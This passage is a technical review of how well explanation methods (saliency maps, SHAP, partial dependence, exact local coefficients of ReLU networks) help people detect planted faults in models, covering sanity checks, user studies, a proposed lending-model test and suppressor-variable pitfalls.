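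Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some methods fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones because of the choice of task. An MNIST image contains nothing except the digit, so the heatmaps for both networks could reasonably highlight it. They therefore built tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the sanity check. The evidence consists mainly of example heatmaps, but it shows that the method can distinguish a trained network from a random one on some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld also warn that the check may be too easy to pass to help in choosing between methods.

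Binder and colleagues found that the randomisation check can give good scores to bad explanations. Two independent images of random noise have almost no structural similarity, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would get an excellent score. Raw gradients in deep ReLU networks look rather like noise, which helps them pass. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient in the check, but it was much better at predicting how the network's output would change when the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs were blurred.

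They also explain why a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on it. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed the next layer, and every value in one group is ten times larger than every value in the other. By their formula, when random weights give the stronger group a positive total, the weaker group's total matches or exceeds it only about 3 per cent of the time. They conclude that the check can show whether an explanation responds to the weights, but can't rank the methods that pass.

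Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to fix the test. Their "smooth" version uses sampling to reduce noise, and their "efficient" version measures how much more complex an explanation becomes after all the weights are randomized, which avoids comparing two images directly. They report that both versions are more reliable. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes the same two changes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the original test on the heatmaps of a new image classifier.

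### Four bugs and 54 testers

Random weights ruin a network's predictions, so the fault is obvious without a heatmap. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) included faults that are closer to ordinary mistakes. They made the background a spurious cue by placing every bird in the training data against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network classified 97 per cent of backgrounds with no animal as "bird" or "dog" according to the scenery, which confirmed the fault without using an explanation method.

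The heatmaps of all 15 methods tested put weight on the background. One measure compared each heatmap with the same method's heatmap for the background without the animal. Scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, but an edge detector could also do well, because most of the background's edges stay the same when an animal is added. When the heatmaps were compared with a plain mask of the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

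The other faults were harder to see in the heatmaps:

- **Wrong labels.** They flipped 10 per cent of the training labels. A mislabelled image had nearly the same heatmap as it did in a network trained with its correct label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.
- **Lost weights.** In VGG-16, guided backpropagation and several related methods again barely responded to random weights in the upper layers.
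- **Unfamiliar inputs.** They gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on digits. For integrated gradients, the heatmaps resembled those of a clothing network (similarity 0.69), but the rankings of the pixels were unrelated (correlation −0.003).

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

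For the normal model, the median ratings were 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the medians fell to 2 with the gradient and SmoothGrad but stayed at 3 with integrated gradients. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended the model. Testers rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1 in the same order, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. A limitation noted in the study is that most people can recognise dogs and might rely more on heatmaps for a task they know less about.

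### Faults that nobody suspects

An analyst who suspects a spurious feature can add it to some images and look at the heatmaps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case in which the analyst doesn't know what to look for. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and gave one class in each dataset a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

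They confirmed each fault by adding the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counting how many moved to the signal's class. A model counted as faulty if more than 85 per cent moved, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did for any of the three signals. The table shows the structural similarity of heatmaps for the hand X-rays with the tag. The "tag-only picture" is an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag.

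| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model and tag-only picture, tagged X-rays | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model and tag-only picture, tagged X-rays | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal models, tagged X-rays | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty and normal models, untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

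The heatmaps highlighted the tag both when the faulty model used it and when the normal model ignored it. For the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient maps matched the tag-only picture better than the faulty model's did, at 0.76 against 0.71. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

An analyst who doesn't know about the tag might see only untagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give no clear warning in this case. However, they regard similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, so three of the methods did produce noticeably different heatmaps for the faulty model. Two normal models trained separately might differ just as much, but the table has no such pair. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may detect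 unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a score that is comparable across all types of explanation.

The 2022 study also had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some saw only predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the most influential training images, or TCAV scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

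| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Participants who used SmoothGrad gave it a median rating one point lower than the normal model's, a difference that could make someone look more closely but was not enough for a rejection.

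### Twenty-four altered networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, supplied the missing comparison between normal models. They trained 12 ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and collected 24 altered versions. For each of 50 images, they calculated an anomaly score:

score = average distance to the 12 normal heatmaps / average distance between the normal heatmaps

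A score well above 1 means that a heatmap differs more from the normal ones than they do from each other. A separate image network computes the distance, which agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. A fault counted as detected if the faulty network's average score exceeded that of every normal network. Under this rule, a thirteenth normal network would have roughly a 1 in 13 chance of raising a false alarm.

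| Alteration | Networks | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | GradCAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise, attacks or stylised images | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on training images | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

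A backdoor makes a network misclassify any image that contains a secret trigger. Caricatures are generated images that show what a layer responds to. All the methods usually detected the alterations in the first row, but a simple accuracy test would have caught most of these because they also reduced ordinary accuracy. None of the methods detected a missing class, although accuracy on that class was zero.

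The results for individual faults also depend on how the program measures distance. Guided backpropagation detected four of the six backdoors with the main distance measure, one with an alternative measure, and five with another.

In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt mixed 40 ordinary images with 40 that brought out the fault, and checked whether the fault images had higher anomaly scores. With integrated gradients, a trigger image had at least a 0.94 probability of scoring higher than an ordinary one for every backdoor. The same method had detected only one of these six networks from ordinary images. An analyst who had images with the trigger could find the fault, which agrees with the 2022 study, but a real attacker would keep the trigger secret.

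Denain and Steinhardt made their tests easy on purpose, so a method's failure is more informative than its success. Real networks differ in much more than their starting weights, and half of the backdoors involved corrupting 30 to 50 per cent of the training data. Denain and Steinhardt also mention a later study by Casper and colleagues (2023), in which most attribution methods roughly located a trigger but didn't beat a simple baseline.

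### Exact coefficients and region maps under randomisation

Exact local coefficients should pass the check with random weights. In the 2018 study, Adebayo and colleagues make this argument for a linear model, whose gradient is its list of weights, and the argument extends to every linear region of a ReLU network. If two networks have the same coefficients throughout some area, their outputs there can differ only by a constant. So if new weights leave the coefficients unchanged, they also leave the effect of every input unchanged.

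The small two-input network shows why the signs matter. Its output weights are 2 for h1 and −1 for h2, which gives the coefficients (1, 3) at the input (1, 0.5). Swapping the two weights changes the coefficients to (1, −3) but leaves the output at this input at 1.0. A coefficient plot shows that the effect of x2 has reversed, but a saliency map of absolute values looks the same.

A plain region map would not show the swap either. The output weights don't affect when h1 and h2 switch, so the four wedges don't move. More generally, randomising the output layer of any ReLU network leaves all its activation patterns unchanged. Region counts, region margins and row counts also stay the same, while the decision boundary and the coefficients and AUC columns of a region table can change. A map without a decision boundary or informative colours therefore can't reveal a fault confined to the output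 layer.

A plot can pass the check and still be hard to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network with a single 3 × 3 image filter followed by ReLUs and a sum. A pixel's coefficient depends only on which of the nine nearby units are on. The pattern of active units is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges, so even a random filter can produce a convincing outline of the object.

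A coefficient plot for tabular data avoids this difficulty because its inputs are named columns instead of pixels, but it can't show that a column with a large coefficient will be useless next year.

### A proposed test for tabular networks

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) calls for a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models. The test proposed here would provide a small set of this kind for coefficient plots, with three faults that matter to a lender.

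Each network trains on 10,000 simulated loan applicants, half of whom default. Each applicant has 12 features, and because the data are simulated, each applicant's true risk is known. Under the correct rule, risk falls as the credit score rises, and the other features have fixed, plausible effects. Each network has two hidden layers of ten units. The researchers train 50 networks with each fault and 50 normal networks, using new data and new starting weights for each one.

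| Fault | How to plant it in the training data | How to confirm it on new applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-sign effect | For the 15 per cent of applicants with the highest loan-to-value ratios, make risk rise with the credit score | Adding 20 points to the credit score raises predicted risk for at least 80 per cent of this group |
| Leaked feature | Add a column that matches the outcome in 95 per cent of rows but is random for new applicants | Switching the column to "default" changes at least 85 per cent of "repay" predictions |
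| Mislabelled subgroup | Record 80 per cent of defaults among self-employed applicants in one district (5 per cent of rows) as repaid | Average predicted risk for this group is at least 20 percentage points too low |

The normal networks must stay well below these thresholds, for example at 10 per cent or less for the first two checks and 5 points for the third. Their data also include the extra column, but with random values, so its presence doesn't reveal the fault. The column also needs a neutral name, such as "account review code". The researchers replace any network that fails its check and report how many they replaced.

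The test compares four displays:

1. A parallel coordinate plot of standardised coefficients, with line widths that show the number of rows in each region and a note of the percentage of rows covered.
2. A SHAP plot with one dot per applicant for each feature, coloured by the feature's value.
3. Partial dependence plots. For each feature, the software gives all applicants the same value, averages the predictions, and repeats this across the feature's range.
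4. A table of predicted and actual default rates by group for 1,000 new applicants with correct labels, without any explanation.

The test needs 120 people with credit-modelling experience, 30 for each display. Each person judges 20 randomly assigned networks, which gives three judgements of each network on each display. Participants receive a description of every column and the expected direction of its effect, but not the proportion of faulty networks. Half of the people using each display also receive a list of possible faults, as in the 2022 experiment. Participants accept or reject each network and, when they reject one, name the feature or group at fault.

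The detection rate is the share of judgements on faulty networks that reject the network for the right reason. The false-alarm rate is the share of judgements on normal networks that reject it for any reason. With 50 networks per fault, a detection rate of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points if each network counts once. Judgements by the same person, or of the same network, are not independent, and the analysis has to allow for this.

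A program can also check for the wrong-sign fault, using a fixed rule for each type of plot. For the coefficient plot, the rule could use the largest positive credit-score coefficient among regions with at least 1 per cent of the rows. For partial dependence, it could use the largest rise in a curve that should fall, and for SHAP, the share of applicants whose credit-score value has the wrong sign. The researchers set each rule's threshold so that it flags 5 per cent of a separate set of 100 normal networks. If the program finds the fault and people don't, the plot contains the information but its design makes it hard to see.

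Partial dependence will probably miss the wrong-sign effect. If the slope is −1 for 85 per cent of applicants and +1 for the rest, the average slope is −0.7, and the curve falls as expected. The coefficient plot should have an advantage here if the regions roughly follow the affected group. All three plots should show a large effect for the leaked column, so detection will depend on whether readers find that suspicious. The mislabelled subgroup should be the hardest fault to detect from the plots, because a low predicted risk for self-employed applicants in one district can look like a genuine pattern. The table of actual default rates has a clear advantage here.

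False alarms matter as much as detection when few models are faulty. Suppose 5 per cent of a bank's models have a fault. With a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 60 per cent, only 7 per cent of rejected models are faulty. With a detection rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, 39 per cent are faulty. Repeating the test with wrong-sign groups that make up 2, 5 and 30 per cent of applicants would show how small a fault each display can reveal.

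## Studies with human readers

A limited search of research preprints found no study testing whether people find more faults with a region map, a profile plot or a region table than without one. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with linear models, SHAP plots and image heatmaps, and from general research on parallel coordinate plots. Some of these displays helped people predict what a model would do. But in three of four experiments, people who saw a linear model's exact coefficients were worse at correcting a large mistake.

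### Exact coefficients and an overpriced apartment

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 3,800 members of the public estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, half of each group had a model with two features (bathrooms and square footage) and half had one with eight. Everyone saw the same details for each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all of them. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

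The model was known to overprice apartments with many bathrooms and few bedrooms, because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. It priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. The researchers invented such an apartment and recorded how much each participant's own estimate differed from the model's, counting a larger difference as a better correction.

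| Experiment | Participants | Setting | Correction by people who saw the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | worse |
| 2 | 750 | prices a tenth as high | worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | people gave their own estimates before seeing the model | no significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | two-feature model only | worse |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | a message pointed out the unusual apartment | no significant difference |

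The coefficients helped people understand the model. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they could follow the formula and still fail to notice that its answer was absurd. In an unplanned analysis of the same experiments, participants who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at both guessing the model's predictions and estimating prices.

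Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The warning in the fourth experiment improved everyone's estimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients, which fits this explanation. However, the warning nearly revealed the answer, so it might have removed the disadvantage whatever the cause.

This experiment matters most for region displays because they also present a local linear model as a list of features with a coefficient for each. The model in the experiment was linear everywhere, so the coefficients described it exactly. Inaccurate explanations therefore can't account for the harm, and replacing LIME or SHAP with exact local coefficients would not remove it.

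A ReLU network could be harder to read because its coefficients can differ from one applicant to the next, whereas the participants practised on one fixed formula. A lending model may also have 55 features instead of eight.

A bank's model validators, by contrast, are professionals who judge a whole model instead of correcting one price at a time, so the coefficients may be more useful to them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment after noticing the large bathroom coefficient, and they say finding such a case would have been harder with a black box. This is a single example from people who built the model, but it is close to what a validator does.

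The eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative coefficient because that number is correlated with the number of bedrooms. The researchers suspect that some participants mistook the negative coefficient for an error.

### Data scientists who trusted the plots

Professional experience doesn't guarantee careful reading of plots. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person had a high income. Six used plots of a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so the curves show the whole model. Five used SHAP plots of a model built from decision trees.

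The researchers prepared the data and questions around six common problems. For example, they changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age.

| Problem | Participants who identified it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with 38 | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included as two features | 3 |
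| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 |
| Data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to guide improvements | 8 |

Participants identified an average of 2.5 problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. They caught the first four problems, which they had to notice in the data or plots, only 11 times out of a possible 44. Common sense may be enough to doubt a model based on 1994 incomes.

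They were still confident that they understood the plots, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience used the same data and models. About half saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These plots made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but didn't significantly change how ready they thought it was for use. Overall, about two-thirds leaned towards deploying the model. Similarly, some testers of animal classifiers in the planted-fault experiments recommended a model after noticing odd heatmaps.

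Only 2 to 6 per cent of people in the survey, depending on the plot, could accurately describe the axis that showed a feature's score, and about half did not understand it at all. They often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true outcomes. People with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

Participants read the additive-model plots more accurately and with less effort than the SHAP plots. The two tools explained different models, so the plots may not be the only reason for the difference, but the models were almost equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904).

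Every participant had a plot and worked with the altered data, so the results can't show whether either plot was better than none, or how often people would have suspected a sound model.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps teach people to predict a classifier's decisions. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images, each with the classifier's decision and a heatmap, and then predicted its decisions on seven new images without heatmaps. One group received no explanations, and a control group saw heatmaps that picked out eye-catching parts of each image without using the classifier.

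There were three tasks, each with about 240 participants after screening, or roughly 30 per group:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- **Leaves.** Participants had to learn how the classifier separated two plant families that most people can't tell apart.
- **Foxes.** The classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In the two animal tasks, the classifier was right on half the images, so a participant who named the animal in each image would do no better than chance. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions over the three tests. An asterisk marks a method that was significantly better than no heatmap.

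| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Raw gradient | 65.6 | 84.8* | 60.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4* | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0* | 85.0* | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9* | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| GradCAM | 82.5* | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. Occlusion and GradCAM worked well for huskies and wolves, where people only needed to see that the classifier was using the background. The raw gradient, which comes from the exact local coefficients, helped little there but was among the best methods for leaves. No method helped with foxes.

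Colin and colleagues also scored each method with the pixel-deletion test. Methods that scored better were no more useful to people and, if anything, slightly less useful. Because the deletion test is a flawed measure of faithfulness, this result is stronger evidence against relying on the test than against the value of faithfulness.

Their explanation for the fox result is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the classifier uses, but not which features of those parts matter. If the ears are highlighted, a reader still doesn't know whether the classifier uses their width or their shape. Consistent with this, the heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. The three tasks differ in many other ways, though, so similarity may not be the cause.

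Coefficient plots for tabular data may have an advantage here because they name each feature and show the sign of its effect, but the experiment included no tabular data. Predicting a model's decisions is also different from finding its faults, although the two were nearly the same in the husky task, where the rule people had to learn was the fault.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also tested heatmaps with users, all of whom had technical backgrounds. Its design could not show whether users performed differently when the network was right than when it was wrong, which is the comparison that matters for debugging.

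### Reading parallel coordinate plots

Research on parallel coordinate plots is older and broader, but the plots in it usually show data, such as one line per car, instead of a model's coefficients. Johansson and Forsell (2016), in *Evaluation of Parallel Coordinates*, found 23 papers that tested these plots or variations of them with users. They did not grade the studies, and they warn that some had few participants or weak reporting. The results depend strongly on the task:

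| Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about cars | 16 | 43% faster than with a database query language |
| Filtering industrial alarms | 12 | 40–80% faster than with a list on complex tasks, no clear gain on simple ones |
| Judging the strength of a correlation | 25 | people could distinguish twice as many levels in scatter plots |
| Reading values | 18 | errors rose sharply with more axes and denser data, but stayed stable in scatter plots |
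| Counting clusters | 20 | colour, transparency and curved lines brought no significant improvement |
| Tracing a group of lines across several axes | 82 | more accurate when the software bundled the lines |

New users of parallel coordinates are often confused at first but learn quickly. The participants in the car study were experts in the query language and had never used parallel coordinates.

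There is little evidence on how the order of the axes affects accuracy. In a study with 12 participants, people found negative correlations about 20 per cent faster with a layout that placed more pairs of axes side by side. Many methods order the axes automatically, but Johansson and Forsell found no adequate research on when to use them and when to let the reader move the axes.

The effect of the number of lines is clearer. More lines make values harder to read, but nobody has established a limit, so the review can't be used to judge whether the 48 lines in the home-lending plot or the roughly 134 in the FICO plot are too many.

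One remedy is to draw the lines gradually. In one test, 43 people needed on average only 37 per cent of the data to detect a pattern, and they were about as accurate as with the full plot. This works for patterns because many lines share them. But a wrong sign may appear in a single line, and a random sample of 37 per cent of the lines would omit that line 63 per cent of the time.

Of these tasks, spotting outliers is probably the closest to checking a coefficient's sign, though not quite the same. To check a sign, the reader looks at one axis for any line on the wrong side of zero. A study with five participants found parallel coordinates efficient for spotting outliers, but Johansson and Forsell consider the evidence too limited to draw a conclusion.

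In another small study, whose task was closer to debugging, three experts used parallel coordinates to examine a program that generates geometric shapes. They found implausible shapes but had difficulty working out how sensitive the shapes were to each setting, because the tool lacked some interactive features. A coefficient plot directly displays sensitivity, which these experts had to infer.

### From these studies to region displays

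For most region displays, researchers have tested something similar with people, but each comparison has an important gap.

| Region display | Nearest display tested with people | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients for one prediction | visible coefficients of a linear model | a network's formula changes between regions |
| Profile plot | additive-model curves | a profile plot has many lines per feature |
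| Coefficient plot | parallel coordinate plots of data | each line is a formula instead of a data row |
| Region map | decision boundaries of simple classifiers | people were teaching the classifier, not checking it |
| Region table | none found | – |

The region-map comparison comes from *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020), which recruited 800 people to teach a classifier by clicking on points in a coloured map. After each click, the program retrained the classifier and drew its decision boundaries over the map. The classifiers were decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, not ReLU networks. The map also showed participants the correct class at every point, information that someone auditing a lending model doesn't have.

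A crowded region map also has too little room for labels. In the toy network with 22 regions, Sudjianto and colleagues could fit labels for only five of the 11 small regions in one quadrant.

Some of the evidence should apply fairly directly to these diagnostics. Reading a value from a crowded parallel coordinate plot is hard whatever the lines represent, so an analyst who cares about one feature is probably better off with a plot of that feature's coefficients alone. Scatter plots are better for showing the relation between two features, which favours PiML's pairwise plot. The additive-model and SHAP studies also give good reason to expect that some people will trust a profile plot without understanding its vertical axis. That axis is harder to explain than an additive model's because each line is centred separately.

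Exact local coefficients might cause people to overlook unusual applicants, as coefficients caused them to overlook the unusual apartment. An experienced validator might avoid this mistake, but both claims are conjecture. More experienced data scientists did read plots better, though nobody has tested them on a network's regions.

A plausible remedy is to warn users when only a few training rows fall in an applicant's region and so share the applicant's formula. The software already has this count. But the warning might not be enough, because an unusual input can fall in a well-populated region. In the apartment experiment, the model was a linear regression, which has a single region, so the three-bathroom apartment shared its formula with every ordinary apartment and would not have triggered the warning. The same can happen in a ReLU network, so the warning should also check the feature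 values. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the coefficients until the user requests them, but they did not test this.

Recent studies of debugging have not filled the gap. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), a small group of users marked spurious concepts in image classifiers that base their decisions on recognisable concepts. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) tested a display of decision trees with two experts, using questions such as which class the model misclassifies most. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) is about order effects. A test of region displays would also have to control for these by varying the order in which people see the networks.

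Data scientists who tried *Gamut*, an interactive display for exploring models, asked to use it in their work. Their interest doesn't show that the display would help them find more faults in models, which would still need to be tested.

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) includes a questionnaire in which people see a model's coefficients and an input, then say whether a change in one feature raises or lowers the output, and by how much. As a first experiment, researchers could ask the same questions about a ReLU network, with some inputs far from a region boundary and others so close that the change crosses it. Comparing the two sets of answers would show whether readers notice when the coefficients stop applying.

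## Where a local linear summary misleads

A reader can draw a wrong conclusion from exact local coefficients even when they describe the network correctly. The reader may apply them to an input in another region, or mistake a fact about the model for a fact about borrowers. Attribution scores share some of these limits, and many have a further one because they combine the network's behaviour near an input with its behaviour near a distant baseline. Most modern language models have no linear regions.

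### Beyond the region

At the input (1, 0.5), the local linear model of the small two-input network is x1 + 3·x2 − 1.5. At (0.2, 0.5) this formula gives 0.2, but the network's output is 0.5. The sums for h1 and h2 both fall to −0.3 there, so both units output 0. The formula still includes their sums, which adds an error of 2·(−0.3) = −0.6 for h1 and −(−0.3) = +0.3 for h2, and the two errors partly cancel.

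The formula's error grows gradually from zero at the region boundary because the output is continuous. As the input moves from (1, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.5), it leaves its region at x1 = 0.5, and at x1 = 0.45 the formula is off by only 0.05. The input travels 0.5 before leaving, although the region margin is 0.35, because the margin is the shortest distance to the boundary in any direction.

Cao and Mai (2026) measured how much boundary crossings matter in released networks in *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders*. A location encoder turns a latitude and longitude into a long list of numbers that other models use. At each site, Cao and Mai moved a fixed distance in 32 directions, recorded how much the encoder's output changed, and fitted an ellipse to the results. The ellipse gives the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates of change. They then calculated the same ratio from the Jacobian,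 which describes the response to an infinitely small move.

| Encoder | Activation function | Distance moved | Gap between the two ratios, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatCLIP | smooth | 1 km | at most 0.24% |
| Climplicit | smooth | 0.1 km | at most 0.24% |
| CSP, trained on satellite images | smooth | 0.1 km | 0.02% |
| CSP, trained on wildlife photographs | leaky ReLU | 0.1 km | 1.0% |
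| SINR | ReLU | 0.3 km | 1.15% |
| GeoCLIP | ReLU | 1 km | 16.7% |

(Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of setting them to zero, so it also has switching boundaries.)

The SINR results are the clearest evidence that the boundaries cause the gap. In three versions of SINR, only 6 to 12 per cent of the circles contained a point whose activation pattern differed from the centre's, but every gap above 0.1 per cent occurred in these circles. In the other circles, the 95th percentile of the gap was at most 0.00002 per cent. For GeoCLIP, every circle crossed a boundary, and a median of 354 units switched within 1 km. Reducing the distance to 0.3 km lowered that median to 108 units, and the median gap away from the poles fell from 3.90 to 1.96 per cent.

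Cao and Mai treat the Jacobian as the reference and count the gap as an error in the ellipse. Someone who wants to know how the encoder responds over a kilometre would count it as an error in the Jacobian. Cao and Mai also warn that a ReLU network's Jacobian at one location may not represent its response even a short distance away.

An analyst doesn't need to extrapolate, because one forward pass through the small network at (0.2, 0.5) gives the correct answer. ExactLine can also find every switching point along the planned change, so a plot can mark where the coefficients stop applying. For the small network with x2 fixed at 0.5, that plot would be flat at 0.5 until x1 reaches 0.5, then rise with a slope of 1.

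### One region per data point

A formula that is exact for one applicant may apply to no one else in the data. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, ran 2,000 held-out points through a simulated ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units. Over five training runs, the points fell into an average of 1,988 regions, so on average at least 1,976 points were alone in their region. They counted regions to confirm that the network was nonlinear, not to evaluate region displays.

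Such a count also gives an estimate of the chance that a new input will land in a region the sample missed. For a random sample, this Good–Turing estimate is the share of points that are alone in their region. It is about 99 per cent for the simulated network and at least 88 per cent for the FICO network, which has 7,423 regions for about 7,900 training rows. A region table for the FICO network would therefore have no entry for nearly nine in ten new applicants. Software can still compute the exact coefficients for each of them, but nobody will have reviewed those coefficients before the network makes its decision.

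However, a network with many regions can still compute a simple function. Kutluozen and colleagues trained the simulated network to recover two numbers from 256 inputs, which were cosine waves computed from those numbers. A linear function of the two numbers explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the network's learned features, and when plotted, the features lay close to a plane.

The network's coefficients still varied from point to point, with a standard deviation of about two-thirds of their average size. This variation is compatible with the simple description because the cosine waves bend the two numbers into a curved surface, and the network must use different coefficients in different places to flatten it. The simple description uses two numbers that are not among the network's 256 inputs, so a plot of the input coefficients would not show it.

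### A coefficient on a feature without a signal

Suppose a lender wants to know how late a borrower tends to pay. The recorded delay x1 is the sum of the borrower's delay s and the bank's processing delay n. A second column, x2, records only n. If s and n are independent, x2 by itself gives no information about the borrower. But x1 − x2 equals s, so the best predictor gives x2 a coefficient of −1, equal in magnitude to the coefficient of x1.

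Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, because it removes noise from another feature. If s and n have equal variance and mean zero, the best linear prediction from x1 alone is x1/2, and its error has half the variance of s. Adding x2 removes the error.

A ReLU network trained on these data would probably learn coefficients close to 1 and −1 in every region that contains data. A coefficient plot would then show processing delay as an important feature with a steady negative effect. The plot would describe the model correctly, since the model would make much worse predictions if the processing records were lost. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that slow processing is a sign of a reliable borrower.

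Haufe and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (2014). For a model with one output, their remedy replaces each coefficient with the covariance between the feature and the output, divided by the variance of the output. They call the result a pattern. In the lending example, where the output is s, the pattern is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (2017). Their method, PatternNet, estimates a pattern for each unit and uses it in place of the unit's weights on the backward pass.

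Most attribution methods have the same problem as the raw coefficients. For a borrower with x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, gradient × input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and SHAP with absent features set to 0 all give scores of 3 and −1. Another version of SHAP replaces absent features with values that are typical given the features that are present. If s and n are normally distributed, this version gives 1.75 and 0.25, which changes the sign of the suppressor's score but doesn't make it zero.

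*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) used simulations to show the problem in SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and permutation importance, which shuffles a column and measures the loss of accuracy. LIME and gradients also have it, as expected for methods that interpret a model's weights. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived formulas for the scores in a two-feature classification problem with correlated noise. Most of the methods studied gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

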